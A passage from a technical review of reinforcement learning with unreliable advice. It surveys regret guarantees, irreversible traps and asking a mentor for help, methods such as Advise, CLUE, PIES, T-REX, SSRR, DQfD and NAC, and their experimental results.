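Both limits grow with √T, so even arbitrary predictions cannot cause a permanent loss in this setting. But the powers of H make the guarantee weak in practice. With 100 states, 10 actions, attempts of 10 steps and a λ of 0.1, the limit for arbitrary predictions is 10 million times √T. Since no learner can lose more than 1 per step, the limit is informative only after 100 trillion steps. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce these powers, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

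The effect of λ also depends on how far apart the actions' values are, which the designer usually doesn't know. The second theorem lets the designer set a maximum regret instead, provided it isn't unrealistically low, and the method adjusts the amount of exploration to fit that limit.

These proofs cover learners that store values in a table. Neural networks can behave less predictably, as *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) found. Networks that started directly from faulty advice fell to near-zero reward between 500,000 and a million steps, and had only partly recovered by two million. When a method kept guiding the network during training, the network ended up outperforming the advice in two of the tests.

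### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists who study algorithms with predictions call the two guarantees consistency and robustness. Consistency describes how well an algorithm does when the advice is good, and robustness limits its loss when the advice is bad. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) traces the field to a 2018 paper by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii. Much of this research concerns algorithms that must decide before they know what will happen next, and it usually measures cost as a ratio. Under the definitions in *Online Line Aggregation with Deadlines* (2026), an algorithm is c-consistent if its expected cost is at most c times the cost of following the advice, and r-robust if its expected cost is at most r times the lowest possible cost, whatever the advice.

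The trade-off can be much harsher than in the bandit problem. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) considers a decision-maker who sees offers one at a time, must accept or reject each immediately, and can accept only one. Let C be the share of the best possible reward that a method guarantees with correct predictions, and R the share it guarantees with arbitrary ones. When the predictions can take any form, C + R cannot exceed 1. A standard method that uses no predictions guarantees 0.5. Following the predictions with probability 0.6 and using the standard method otherwise guarantees 0.8 if the predictions are right, but only 0.2 if they are wrong. The decision-maker cannot make up for a bad choice later, whereas a bandit learner can change its choice thousands of times.

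Trusting advice more can also bring almost no benefit. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) gives formulas for the consistency and robustness ratios based on the level of trust and a problem parameter R. When R is 100, raising trust from zero to a high level improves the consistency ratio only from 100.5 to 100.05, but worsens the robustness ratio from 100.5 to about 1,000. For large R, the best policy is to trust the advice completely if it meets a known standard of reliability and to ignore it otherwise.

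Recent work closer to reinforcement learning shows how much these guarantees depend on the setting. *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (2025) uses a single advance prediction of where each action leads instead of predicted values. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies repeated games against opponents that are also learning. It proves that no method can, in every such game, both benefit from accurate advice and keep regret sublinear when the advice is inaccurate. The proof uses an opponent that steers the learner away from the moves the learner would need to make to benefit. In Golowich and Moitra's bandit, by contrast, each option's average reward is fixed, whatever the learner does.

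Their guarantees also require the learner to see the true reward. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that sees only other people's judgements, and in some situations most of those people are hostile. The researchers prove that no way of combining the judgements can recover the truth in those situations, but that occasional outside audits are enough. Moya and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for faulty verifiers. Using a tenth as many audits roughly triples the part of the regret limit that depends on them. Another part grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, unless the learner's tolerance for error is zero.

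*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, warns that practical safeguards provide guarantees only after someone analyzes the specific problem. A confidence interval that protects a bandit learner may be useless in a different problem.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner may be unable to test advice safely, because trying a wrong action can do permanent harm. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a world with two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is. Action b leads to a trap, a state the learner can never leave, where every reward is 0. In a second world, a and b are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

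Advice helps only as far as the learner can trust it. Suppose one of two actions is safe and the other leads to a permanent trap, where the learner loses 1 per step. An advisor says which action is safe, and the learner follows this advice with probability p. Only the first move matters, because a learner that survives it knows which action is safe. Over T steps, the learner loses (1 − p)T on average if the advice is right and pT if it is wrong. These losses always add up to T, so reducing the loss when the advice is wrong increases the loss when it is right by the same amount. An exploration phase doesn't help, because the learner can fall into the trap while exploring.

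Many proofs avoid this problem by restarting the learner. In Golowich and Moitra's setting, every attempt ends after H steps, so a trap can ruin only the rest of one attempt. Other researchers define regret so that each period counts only the losses the learner could still have avoided after its earlier mistakes. Kosoy points out that a learner can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret under that definition. She adds that standard algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Sublinear regret therefore rules out a lasting loss only if it is measured against a policy that avoided the traps from the start.

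Kosoy's own solution lets the learner hand individual moves to an advisor. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and drops those that its observations make unlikely. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise, it lets the advisor move and watches. This works if the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability in every state. The advisor can be poor in other respects, and in a world without traps, even an advisor that chose at random would be enough.

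Under these conditions regret is sublinear. If the learner plans about 10,000 steps ahead, its regret is of order 1,000 and it hands about ten moves over to the advisor, ignoring factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. But the guarantee doesn't cover the most harmful bad advice, because it assumes that the advisor is never wrong about which actions are fatal, even if it is sometimes wrong about which action is best.

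Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proved that a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to worlds with infinitely many states. Its learner asks for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about, and assumes that the mentor's answer in one situation is about as good in a similar one. The learner's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, but only barely when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With ten numbers, the upper bound on the average loss per step, again ignoring constants, is still 0.53 after a million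 steps and takes 10²² steps to reach 0.1.

That proof compares the learner with the mentor rather than with the best policy. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be mediocre, and their learner never sees a reward that could reveal this. If the mentor earns 0.7 per step where 0.9 is possible, a learner that settles at 0.7 has no regret by their definition, even though it has plateaued below the best possible reward.

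## Experiments with simulated advisors in small tasks

The limits on regret cover the worst possible advice and leave out constants, so they are little help in estimating how much harm a moderately bad advisor does in practice. To measure this, researchers usually write a program that acts as the advisor. They work out the best action in every situation, by hand or by solving the task, and then set the exact probability that the program recommends something else. With human advisors, they could only estimate the error rate, and few people would be willing to repeat the same lesson hundreds of times.

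### Treating labels as evidence

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to use advice without turning it into a reward. In its method, Advise, an advisor labels the learner's latest move "right" or "wrong". The designer supplies one number, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct.

Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If it is the best action, the probability of those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)^r × C^w. Only the difference Δ = r − w affects the comparison, and if both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is best is

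C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Δ is 2. When C is 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. When C is 0.55, it gives 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.60, and Δ would have to be 14 to reach 0.94.

The learner also has its own policy, which comes from a version of Q-learning that stores a range of plausible values for each action and uses them to calculate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose a state has two actions. The first has a Δ of 2 and a probability of 0.3 from the learner's own experience, and the second has no labels. With a C of 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 and 0.7 × 0.06, so the learner picks the first action 87% of the time. With a C of 0.55, it picks the first action only 39% of the time.

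Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the learner had to eat two food pellets on a 5 by 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The learner gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for dying.

The three other methods convert labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds the numbers to the task's reward. Action biasing adds them to the value estimates only when the learner chooses an action, and control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the labels alone. The table gives total reward over 300 attempts, averaged over 500 runs and scaled so that 0 matches a learner without advice and 1 is the maximum possible.

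| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every move, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On every move, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| On a tenth of moves, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
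| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| On half of moves, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original results table swaps the settings for the 55% and one-tenth conditions, but the captions of the learning curves and the discussion show which is which.)

Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests and never fell noticeably below the unadvised learner. These scores are totals, so they combine learning speed with final performance. Control sharing's score of −2.87 could come from very slow learning or from a plateau.

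The comparison also favoured Advise, which had the true value of C, while the researchers tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings in the other conditions. When they varied the size of action biasing's reward, the best size for Pac-Man with 55% correct labels was zero, which means ignoring the advisor. Advise scored −0.01, no better than ignoring the advisor.

The main advantage of Advise is that its setting, C, depends only on the advisor, while the rival methods' settings also depend on the task. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, where the advisor labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise beat the unadvised learner over 50,000 attempts. The rival methods, with their earlier settings, made almost no difference.

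### When the learner misjudges its advisor

Griffith and colleagues also gave the learner wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 removed most of the benefit because the learner gave the advisor's labels little weight. An estimate of 1.0 unexpectedly made learning faster than the correct value did.

Overconfidence probably did no harm here because the learner soon corrected its mistakes. Under the formula, a learner with an estimate of 1.0 follows whichever action has the highest Δ. A false "right" can lead it to a bad move, but repeating that move brings more labels, four-fifths of them correct, so the move soon no longer has the highest Δ. This correction takes much longer when labels are rare, and the researchers warn that overestimating C can then produce a worse policy.

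An advisor that is wrong more often than right is harmless if the learner knows it. If C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.2, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a 0.06 probability of being optimal. The labels are therefore as informative as those of an advisor with a C of 0.8. Griffith and colleagues argue that any C other than 0.5 provides enough information in the long run.

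Learning is at risk when the designer sets C to 0.8 but the true value is 0.2. After ten labels, the best action has on average two "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones, and the formula gives it a probability of about 0.0002. The labels keep accumulating, so the learner recovers only if evidence from its own experience grows faster than evidence from the false labels. The experiments tested no consistency below 0.55, so they don't show whether learning would be delayed or would plateau.

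Advise also assumes that errors are random, as if the advisor knew the right answer but the message sometimes got garbled. If an advisor is instead right 95% of the time overall but always wrong in one state, every visit to that state adds another false label, which the formula counts as new evidence.

### Estimating reliability during training

Griffith and colleagues left the problem of estimating C during training to later work. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, addressed it for advisors that recommend actions. Their method, CLUE, keeps a record for each advisor. If an advisor has made n recommendations and x of them matched the action that the learner itself rated best, its estimated reliability is

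(x + 1) / (n + 2)

The learner's estimate of an advisor's reliability starts at 0.5 and would fall to 2/12, or 0.17, for an advisor with one match in ten recommendations. When only one advisor has commented on a situation, the learner follows the advice with a probability equal to this estimate, but ignores the advice if its confidence is below 0.25. When several have commented, the learner combines their recommendations with a calculation similar to the one in Advise.

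The method's weakness is that the learner has to judge advice by its own estimates, which are poor at first, so good advice will often look wrong. Love and colleagues tested whether the method works anyway in 100 randomly generated problems with 1,024 situations and eight actions. Each choice was independent of the previous one, which makes judging advice easier than in a game where the benefit of a move comes much later.

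Over 80,000 trials, the estimated reliability of an advisor that was always right reached 0.914, while the estimate for one that was always wrong fell to 0.020. With the perfect advisor, a learner that obeyed every recommendation learned fastest, and CLUE was slower but still beat the unadvised learner. With the advisor that was always wrong, the obedient learner never reached the best policy. CLUE avoided this plateau, and its learning curve was almost identical to that of the unadvised learner.

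The researchers also gave the learner seven advisors at once, ranging from always wrong to always right. CLUE ranked all seven correctly, although its estimates were too close to the middle, ending at 0.820 for the perfect advisor and 0.114 for the worst. It still learned faster than with the perfect advisor alone, because it received more advice and could compare recommendations.

Like Advise, CLUE assumes that an advisor is equally reliable in every situation and throughout training. Love and colleagues point out that a malicious advisor could break this assumption by giving good advice where little is at stake and bad advice where the rewards are high.

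### Advice that looks good at first

PIES fades advice out on a fixed schedule, and a designer has to guess the right one. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaced the schedule with a choice that the learner makes before every attempt. The learner follows either the advice or its own policy, then uses the reward it collects to decide which to follow next.

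This resembles a bandit with two options, except that one of the options improves with practice. A beginner's own policy earns little, so mediocre advice looks better in early comparisons. If the learner then mostly follows the advice, its own policy gets few chances to prove itself. The researchers designed three methods that allow for this:

- Lazy PIES follows each option half the time until the average reward from the advice falls below the average from its own policy, then drops the advice for good.
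- Racing PIES also alternates, but drops the advice only when its most optimistic forecast is worse than a cautious estimate for the learner's own policy.
- UCB-PIES follows the option with the more optimistic forecast, and its forecasts assume that performance never declines with practice.

One study tested three kinds of advice in a 20 by 20 grid, where reaching the goal in the far corner had a reward of 100 and each step had a reward of -0.1. Good advice rewarded moves towards the goal, and adversarial advice rewarded moves away from it. "Friendly but sub-optimal" advice rewarded moves east, which led to a nearer exit worth only 5.

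The friendly advice was the hardest to reject. A learner that follows it earns about 3 points per attempt, compared with about 96 for the shortest path to the goal. But a beginner that wanders until the attempt ends after 2,000 steps loses 200 points, so an early comparison strongly favours the friendly advice, an advantage that adversarial advice lacks.

The return curves, which show how quickly each method learned and the level it finally reached, match this reasoning. Lazy PIES, a simple method that usually chose the option with the better average so far, kept following the friendly advice and stayed on a plateau. UCB-PIES found the best policy almost as quickly as an unadvised learner, and Racing PIES found it later. With adversarial advice, Lazy PIES dropped the advisor from the start, while the other two methods were briefly misled and then recovered. All three learned faster when the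 advice was good.

Lazy and Racing PIES never drop the learner's own policy, so bad advice cannot limit final performance if that policy eventually becomes optimal. How long this takes depends on the learner's early failures. Suppose its own policy loses 200 in each of the first 100 attempts and then earns 96 every time. It would take another 219 attempts for that policy's average to overtake the friendly advice's average of 3. Satsangi and Behboudian also tested their methods with neural networks, on balancing a pole and on the video game Pong, but only with competent advisors, so their evidence about rejecting bad advice comes from the grid.

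### How often to obey

A simpler defence is to ignore some of the advice at random, as the less obedient learners did in the table-wiping task described earlier. Cruz and colleagues found that flawless advice was still valuable to learners that followed only a quarter of it. When learners received advice on a quarter of moves, raising its accuracy from 80% to 95% took them from doing about as well as unadvised learners to doing about as well as those with a flawless advisor.

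One reason is that a single wrong move, such as picking up the cup while holding the sponge, could end the attempt with a penalty of −1. Suppose an attempt takes 20 moves, and the learner has a 25% chance of receiving advice on each move and always follows it. The chance of following wrong advice at least once is 64% if the advisor is right 80% of the time, but 22% if it is right 95% of the time. When a quarter of the advice was wrong, giving more of it slightly reduced the reward.

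Cruz and colleagues plotted reward over 500 attempts, which shows how fast the learner improved and how much reward it was earning by the end. But the advisor kept intervening throughout, so a low final reward may partly reflect bad advice the learner was still following rather than what it had learned. Separating the two would require testing the learner with the advisor switched off.

When a learner stores advice, mistakes in that advice last longer. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner stored one recommendation for each state, so the advisor gave advice about 255 times on average instead of about 134,590. The advisor was right about 95% of the time, a figure taken from an earlier trial with people.

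A learner that always obeyed its stored advice began well but got worse as it collected more wrong recommendations, until the car could no longer build enough momentum. At that error rate, 255 recommendations would include about 13 mistakes. The advisor made mistakes at random, but because the learner stored them, it repeated each one whenever the car returned to the same state.

A second learner reused stored advice 80% of the time at first, and this probability fell by 5% after each attempt. It learned almost immediately and outperformed both the obedient learner and an unadvised one. These results are curves of steps per attempt, so they show how quickly each learner improved as well as the level it reached.

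Bignold and colleagues also tested advisors that judge each move by adding a reward or penalty after it. When 48% of these judgements were correct, a learner that stored them and gradually dropped them still learned faster than an unadvised one. A second learner, which received new judgements throughout training, solved the task but never found the best solution. The two learners differed in the amount of advice as well as in storage, since the first received 117 judgements on average and the second received 486,503. When 24% of the judgements were correct, neither learner solved the task. In principle, the first learner should have recovered eventually as its advice faded, so its failure may have been a very long delay.

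Inaccurate advice does less harm when the penalties for mistakes are small. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) describes a neural network that learned to find its way through a maze of similar-looking walls from the images on the screen. It lost only half a point for a wrong turn, compared with the 15,000 it gained for reaching the goal, and it received advice only when its confidence in its own estimates was low. Even an advisor with 50% accuracy led to better results than no advisor.

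The unadvised network performed worse even though it had more chances to learn, with up to 1,500 actions per attempt compared with 1,000 for the advised networks. Frazier and Riedl plotted scores over at least 250 attempts, but repeated some conditions as few as five times. Their result mainly concerns learning speed, since the unadvised network had trouble converging in early tests.

### A rule about ladders

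Programmed advisors usually make mistakes at random, but a person is more likely to give a sensible rule that fails in some situations. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in the video game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her baby. The researchers gave the learner the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" and raised the estimated value of going up above that of any other action on a ladder. The kangaroo began climbing down ladders to climb back up them.

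The bicycle circled for a similar reason. Raising the estimate overstates the value of being on a ladder, and this error spreads back to the moves that lead there. The method did not subtract the bonus when the kangaroo left the ladder, as potential-based shaping would.

The measured results are weaker than the description suggests. The researchers scored the learner's final policy by how many of a few rules, written by the language model GPT-5, it obeyed. This score measures neither learning speed nor final reward. With the ladder rule alone, the policy scored 100%, the same as without advice. Its score fell to 67%, or two out of three rules, only when the researchers combined the ladder rule with reward shaping. In a harder version with a hostile monkey, it scored 25% with or without either form of guidance.

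Golivand and colleagues got better results when the learner asked an expert about the states where it was least certain. In the version with the monkey, three questions raised the score from 25% to 75%, or to 100% when the expert also named the features that justified the advice. The learner followed this advice only some of the time, so it could still try other actions, but the researchers left unreliable experts to future work.

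Language models can also act as advisors, as in the 2026 experiment *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*. Their mistakes may resemble the ladder rule more than random noise, since one misunderstanding can produce the same bad advice in every similar situation. A single reliability score, as in CLUE, would give little protection against a model that is usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of situation. The learner would need a separate score for each kind of situation, which Love and colleagues describe as a difficult problem and leave unsolved.

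## Experiments with flawed demonstrations and weak teacher policies

A demonstration shows the learner every move the demonstrator made, including those they did not mean to teach. For example, someone steering a robot arm towards a cup may hesitate, overshoot and correct, and the recording includes all of it. How much these faults limit the learner depends first on whether it also has a separate reward signal and, if so, on how the designer combines that reward with the demonstrations.

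### Copying without a reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The training uses no reward, so the network cannot learn that a demonstrated action was poor.

Even a nearly perfect copy can do much worse than its teacher. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit for tasks in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the teacher on an average share ε of steps, measured in the situations the teacher visits, then over T steps

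cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

With an ε of 0.001 and a T of 100, the copy may lose up to 10 extra units. T is squared because one wrong move can take the copy into situations the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow and may lose 1 unit on every remaining step. An ε of 0.001 means an average of 0.1 mistakes per 100-step attempt. In the worst case, all the mistakes happen on the first step, so a tenth of attempts lose 100 units each, for an average loss of 10. The average loss would be about 5 if mistakes were spread evenly over the attempt, and only 0.1 if the copy recovered at once from each mistake.

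These losses are in addition to the teacher's own faults. In a later method, DAgger, the teacher labels the situations that the copy's own actions lead to. Fewer errors accumulate as a result, but the new labels come from the same imperfect teacher.

Copying can remove a teacher's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. If a teacher correctly turns left at a junction 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among three wrong actions, a copy that always takes the teacher's most common action turns left every time and outperforms the teacher. If the teacher instead has a habit of turning right, the copy learns the habit, and more recordings only strengthen it. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit: cloning can improve on the demonstrator only as far as the best prediction of the demonstrator's actions does.

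Averaging can also create new mistakes. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises the squared error in the steering angle learns to drive straight at it.

The best-known test with people of differing skill is robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Several tasks come with 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator and a mixed set of 300 from six operators, whom the researchers graded as worse, adequate or better. On the harder tasks, policies trained to imitate the mixed set succeeded less often, despite the extra data. Networks with a memory of recent observations performed better, perhaps because they could use recent movements to work out which operator's style to continue. The researchers also tested methods that learn from rewards stored in the recordings, without further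 practice. In principle, these methods can be used to separate good moves from bad, but on the human data they mostly did worse than imitation with memory.

### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

A learner could outperform a clumsy demonstrator if it knew the demonstrator's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward from the demonstrations and then training a policy on it. Standard versions infer a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so they treat the mistakes as part of the goal. To surpass the demonstrator, the learner needs additional information that separates mistakes from intentions.

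Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to score each moment of a demonstration. If demonstrations A and B have total scores of R(A) and R(B), the network's predicted probability that B is better is

e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the scores total 3 for B and 2 for A, the predicted probability that B ranks higher is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the rankings, and a learner then practises with the scores as its reward. If better demonstrations contain more of some feature, such as progress through a level, the learner can pursue that feature further than any demonstrator did.

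Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The learner beat the best demonstration in seven games, although each score is the best average among three seeds. Its exceptional score in Q\*bert came from luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. The inferred reward matched the true score poorly in that game, so the high score may have been partly luck. In Pong, the inferred reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. In Hero, the learner scored zero, while a program that copied the demonstrations scored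 2,167.

T-REX needs rankings that are mostly right. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the ranked pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations. The workers' rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, and the learner still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked recordings of human novices, the learner beat the best player in three of five games.

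Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, did without a human ranker by generating worse behaviour themselves. Their method, SSRR, has four steps:

1. It infers a provisional reward and policy from the demonstrations by standard means.
2. It replaces a growing share of the policy's moves with random ones and records the results.
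3. It scores these recordings with the provisional reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the fall in score as randomness increases.
4. It trains a new reward to match the curve, then trains a policy on that reward.

The final policies earned 263%, 292% and 341% of the demonstrations' average reward on three simulated robots. D-REX, an earlier method that also added noise, reached 149%, 139% and 189%. For both methods, the researchers inferred five rewards per task and kept the one that best matched the true reward, which requires knowing the true reward.

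A real robot arm also learned to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. It succeeded on 75% of its attempts and, based on ten successful strokes, returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator.

SSRR assumes that a policy's performance falls along an S-shaped curve as its actions become more random. Chen and colleagues found that such curves fitted almost perfectly in ten simulated environments, but they tested well-trained policies, while SSRR has to work with policies copied from poor demonstrations.

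Adding noise can reveal that a demonstrator is clumsy, but probably not that they have the wrong goal. If a demonstrator always walks to the wrong exit, mixing in random moves would make them reach it less often, so SSRR would probably infer that the wrong exit was the goal. A ranking of the demonstrations could correct this if the person ranking them knew the right exit and some demonstrations came closer to it than others.

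Shah and colleagues' method, MinSubFI, requires neither rankings nor added noise. They assume that people settle for acceptable performance, as when a novice lands a simulated lunar module safely but slowly and jerkily. The designer lists measurable costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. For each cost, the learner pays a penalty of

max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

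where α is a positive number that the method adjusts during training. With an α of 2, matching the demonstrator leaves a penalty of 1, and the penalty reaches zero only when the learner's cost is lower by 0.5. A demonstration that the learner already beats by this margin on every cost no longer affects training, so the worst demonstrations drop out first.

If the penalty is zero for every cost, the learner is at least as good as the demonstrator under any positive weighting of the listed costs. The guarantee doesn't cover costs the designer left out. Shah and colleagues report that their method met this standard much more often than existing methods, but they describe its true rewards only as "competitive".

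Some good demonstrations are useless to a learner that can't move the way the demonstrator does. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, give the example of a car that can turn freely demonstrating a route to one that can't turn. Their method estimates how closely the learner could follow each demonstration and gives more weight to those that are both feasible and successful. It also adjusts for the starting point, since a car that starts next to the goal gets more reward than an equally well-driven car that starts far away. The method needs the total reward of every demonstration, but not the full reward function.

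### A permanent penalty for disagreeing

When the learner can practise for the true reward, a poor demonstration need not limit it. It can still do so if the program keeps rewarding imitation. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD, which Hester and colleagues introduced in 2017, has this problem. It combines ordinary Q-learning with a penalty at each demonstrated situation:

penalty = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

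The maximum runs over all actions, and the margin m(a) is zero for the demonstrated action and a fixed value for every other action. The penalty disappears only when the demonstrated action's estimate exceeds all others by at least the margin. The penalty helps at first because recordings of good play don't show that the untried actions are worse.

Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 0.8 and an alternative is worth 0.9. Practice pulls each estimate towards its true value with a force equal to the remaining gap, while the penalty pushes the first estimate up and the second down with a constant force λ. The estimates settle at 0.8 + λ and 0.9 − λ, as long as the margin is large enough for the penalty to still apply. With a λ of 0.1, they end up swapped, at 0.9 and 0.8. Any λ above 0.05 makes the learner prefer the worse action, however long it practises.

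In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested DQfD and their own method, normalized actor-critic (NAC), in a small grid world with two routes to a goal. They demonstrated only the longer route, and both methods learned it. After both practised in the grid, NAC switched to the shorter route, while DQfD plateaued, still taking the longer one.

NAC uses the same update for demonstrations and practice, with no separate imitation penalty. The update depends on whether an action turned out better or worse than estimated, and raising one action's estimate also lowers the others in the same situation. With nine equally likely actions, a result that is better than estimated by 1 raises the chosen action's estimate by 8/9 and lowers each of the others by 1/9, before scaling by the learning rate. A result that is worse than estimated does the reverse.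 The learner therefore follows demonstrations when it has no evidence against them, but low rewards can turn it away from bad ones.

The researchers then tested both methods on Torcs, a racing game in which the learner sees the track as a small grey image. A trained program supplied the demonstrations, but in 30%, 50% or 80% of cases it took the action it rated worst. These flawed demonstrations harmed behaviour cloning most and DQfD less, while NAC performed best at all three levels. In another test, the demonstrations were recordings of three non-experts who each drove for three hours. DQfD did better at first, but NAC soon overtook it and finished highest.

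Gao and colleagues published these results as curves, without final scores. NAC also beat DQfD with good demonstrations, so its lead with faulty ones reflects more than resistance to errors. The method needs demonstrations that include rewards, which a video of someone performing a task normally wouldn't.

### Filtering, fading and switching

Designers can keep an imitation penalty if they give the learner a way to avoid it. *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. Both start by training a copy of the demonstrator, which then suggests an action in every situation the learner meets.

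The first is a filter based on value estimates:

1. The copy suggests an action, and the learner's policy proposes its own.
2. The learner estimates the value of both.
3. If the suggested action has the higher estimate, training pulls the policy towards it. Otherwise, the imitation penalty is zero for that situation.

An agent early in training might rate its own action at 0.3 and the suggested action at 0.5, so it imitates the suggestion. Once practice has raised its rating of its own action to 0.7, it stops imitating in that situation, though it may continue in others.

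The filter depends on the learner's estimates, which are poor early in training, as they were in CLUE. As in the bandit problem, underrating a good suggestion does more harm than overrating a bad one, because the learner ignores the good suggestion and may have to find the action by exploration.

The second way fades the teacher's influence on a schedule. After t steps, the imitation penalty has a weight of

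max(1 − t/T, 0)

where T is the number of steps after which the teacher no longer counts. If T is 500,000, the weight is 0.5 after 250,000 steps. Liu and colleagues also add the copy's suggestions to the learner's random exploration, with a weight that fades in the same way, so a simulated walking robot spends less time falling over in its first attempts. Their demonstrations included failures, and they report faster learning and better final performance in some of the walking tasks.

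As with PIES, the designer has to guess the right schedule without knowing how good the teacher is. Even a well-timed schedule restores only the learner's objective, and may not undo the effects of early training on the network.

The third protection is to switch between teachers according to the situation. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for learners with several teachers, none of which has to be good everywhere. In outline:

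1. The learner estimates how much reward each teacher would collect from the current situation onwards, and how much its own policy would collect.
2. If a teacher has the highest estimate, the learner imitates that teacher there.
3. If its own policy has the highest estimate, the learner improves by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. It updates the estimates as it gains experience and repeats the comparison in every situation.

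Suppose one teacher is good at corridors and another at doors. In a corridor, the estimates might be 0.7 for the first teacher, 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the learner. At a door, they might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The learner imitates the teacher with the higher estimate in each place, so it can outperform both over the whole route. It stops imitating them when its own estimates exceed theirs, so it needs no preset schedule. The PIES variants of Satsangi and Behboudian made a similar choice only once per attempt, so they had to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

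This protection also depends on good estimates. To estimate how much reward a teacher would collect, the learner has to see what happens when that teacher acts. This lowers the learner's reward if the teacher is poor, and it may be dangerous outside a simulation.

### Teachers that are wrong in a few places

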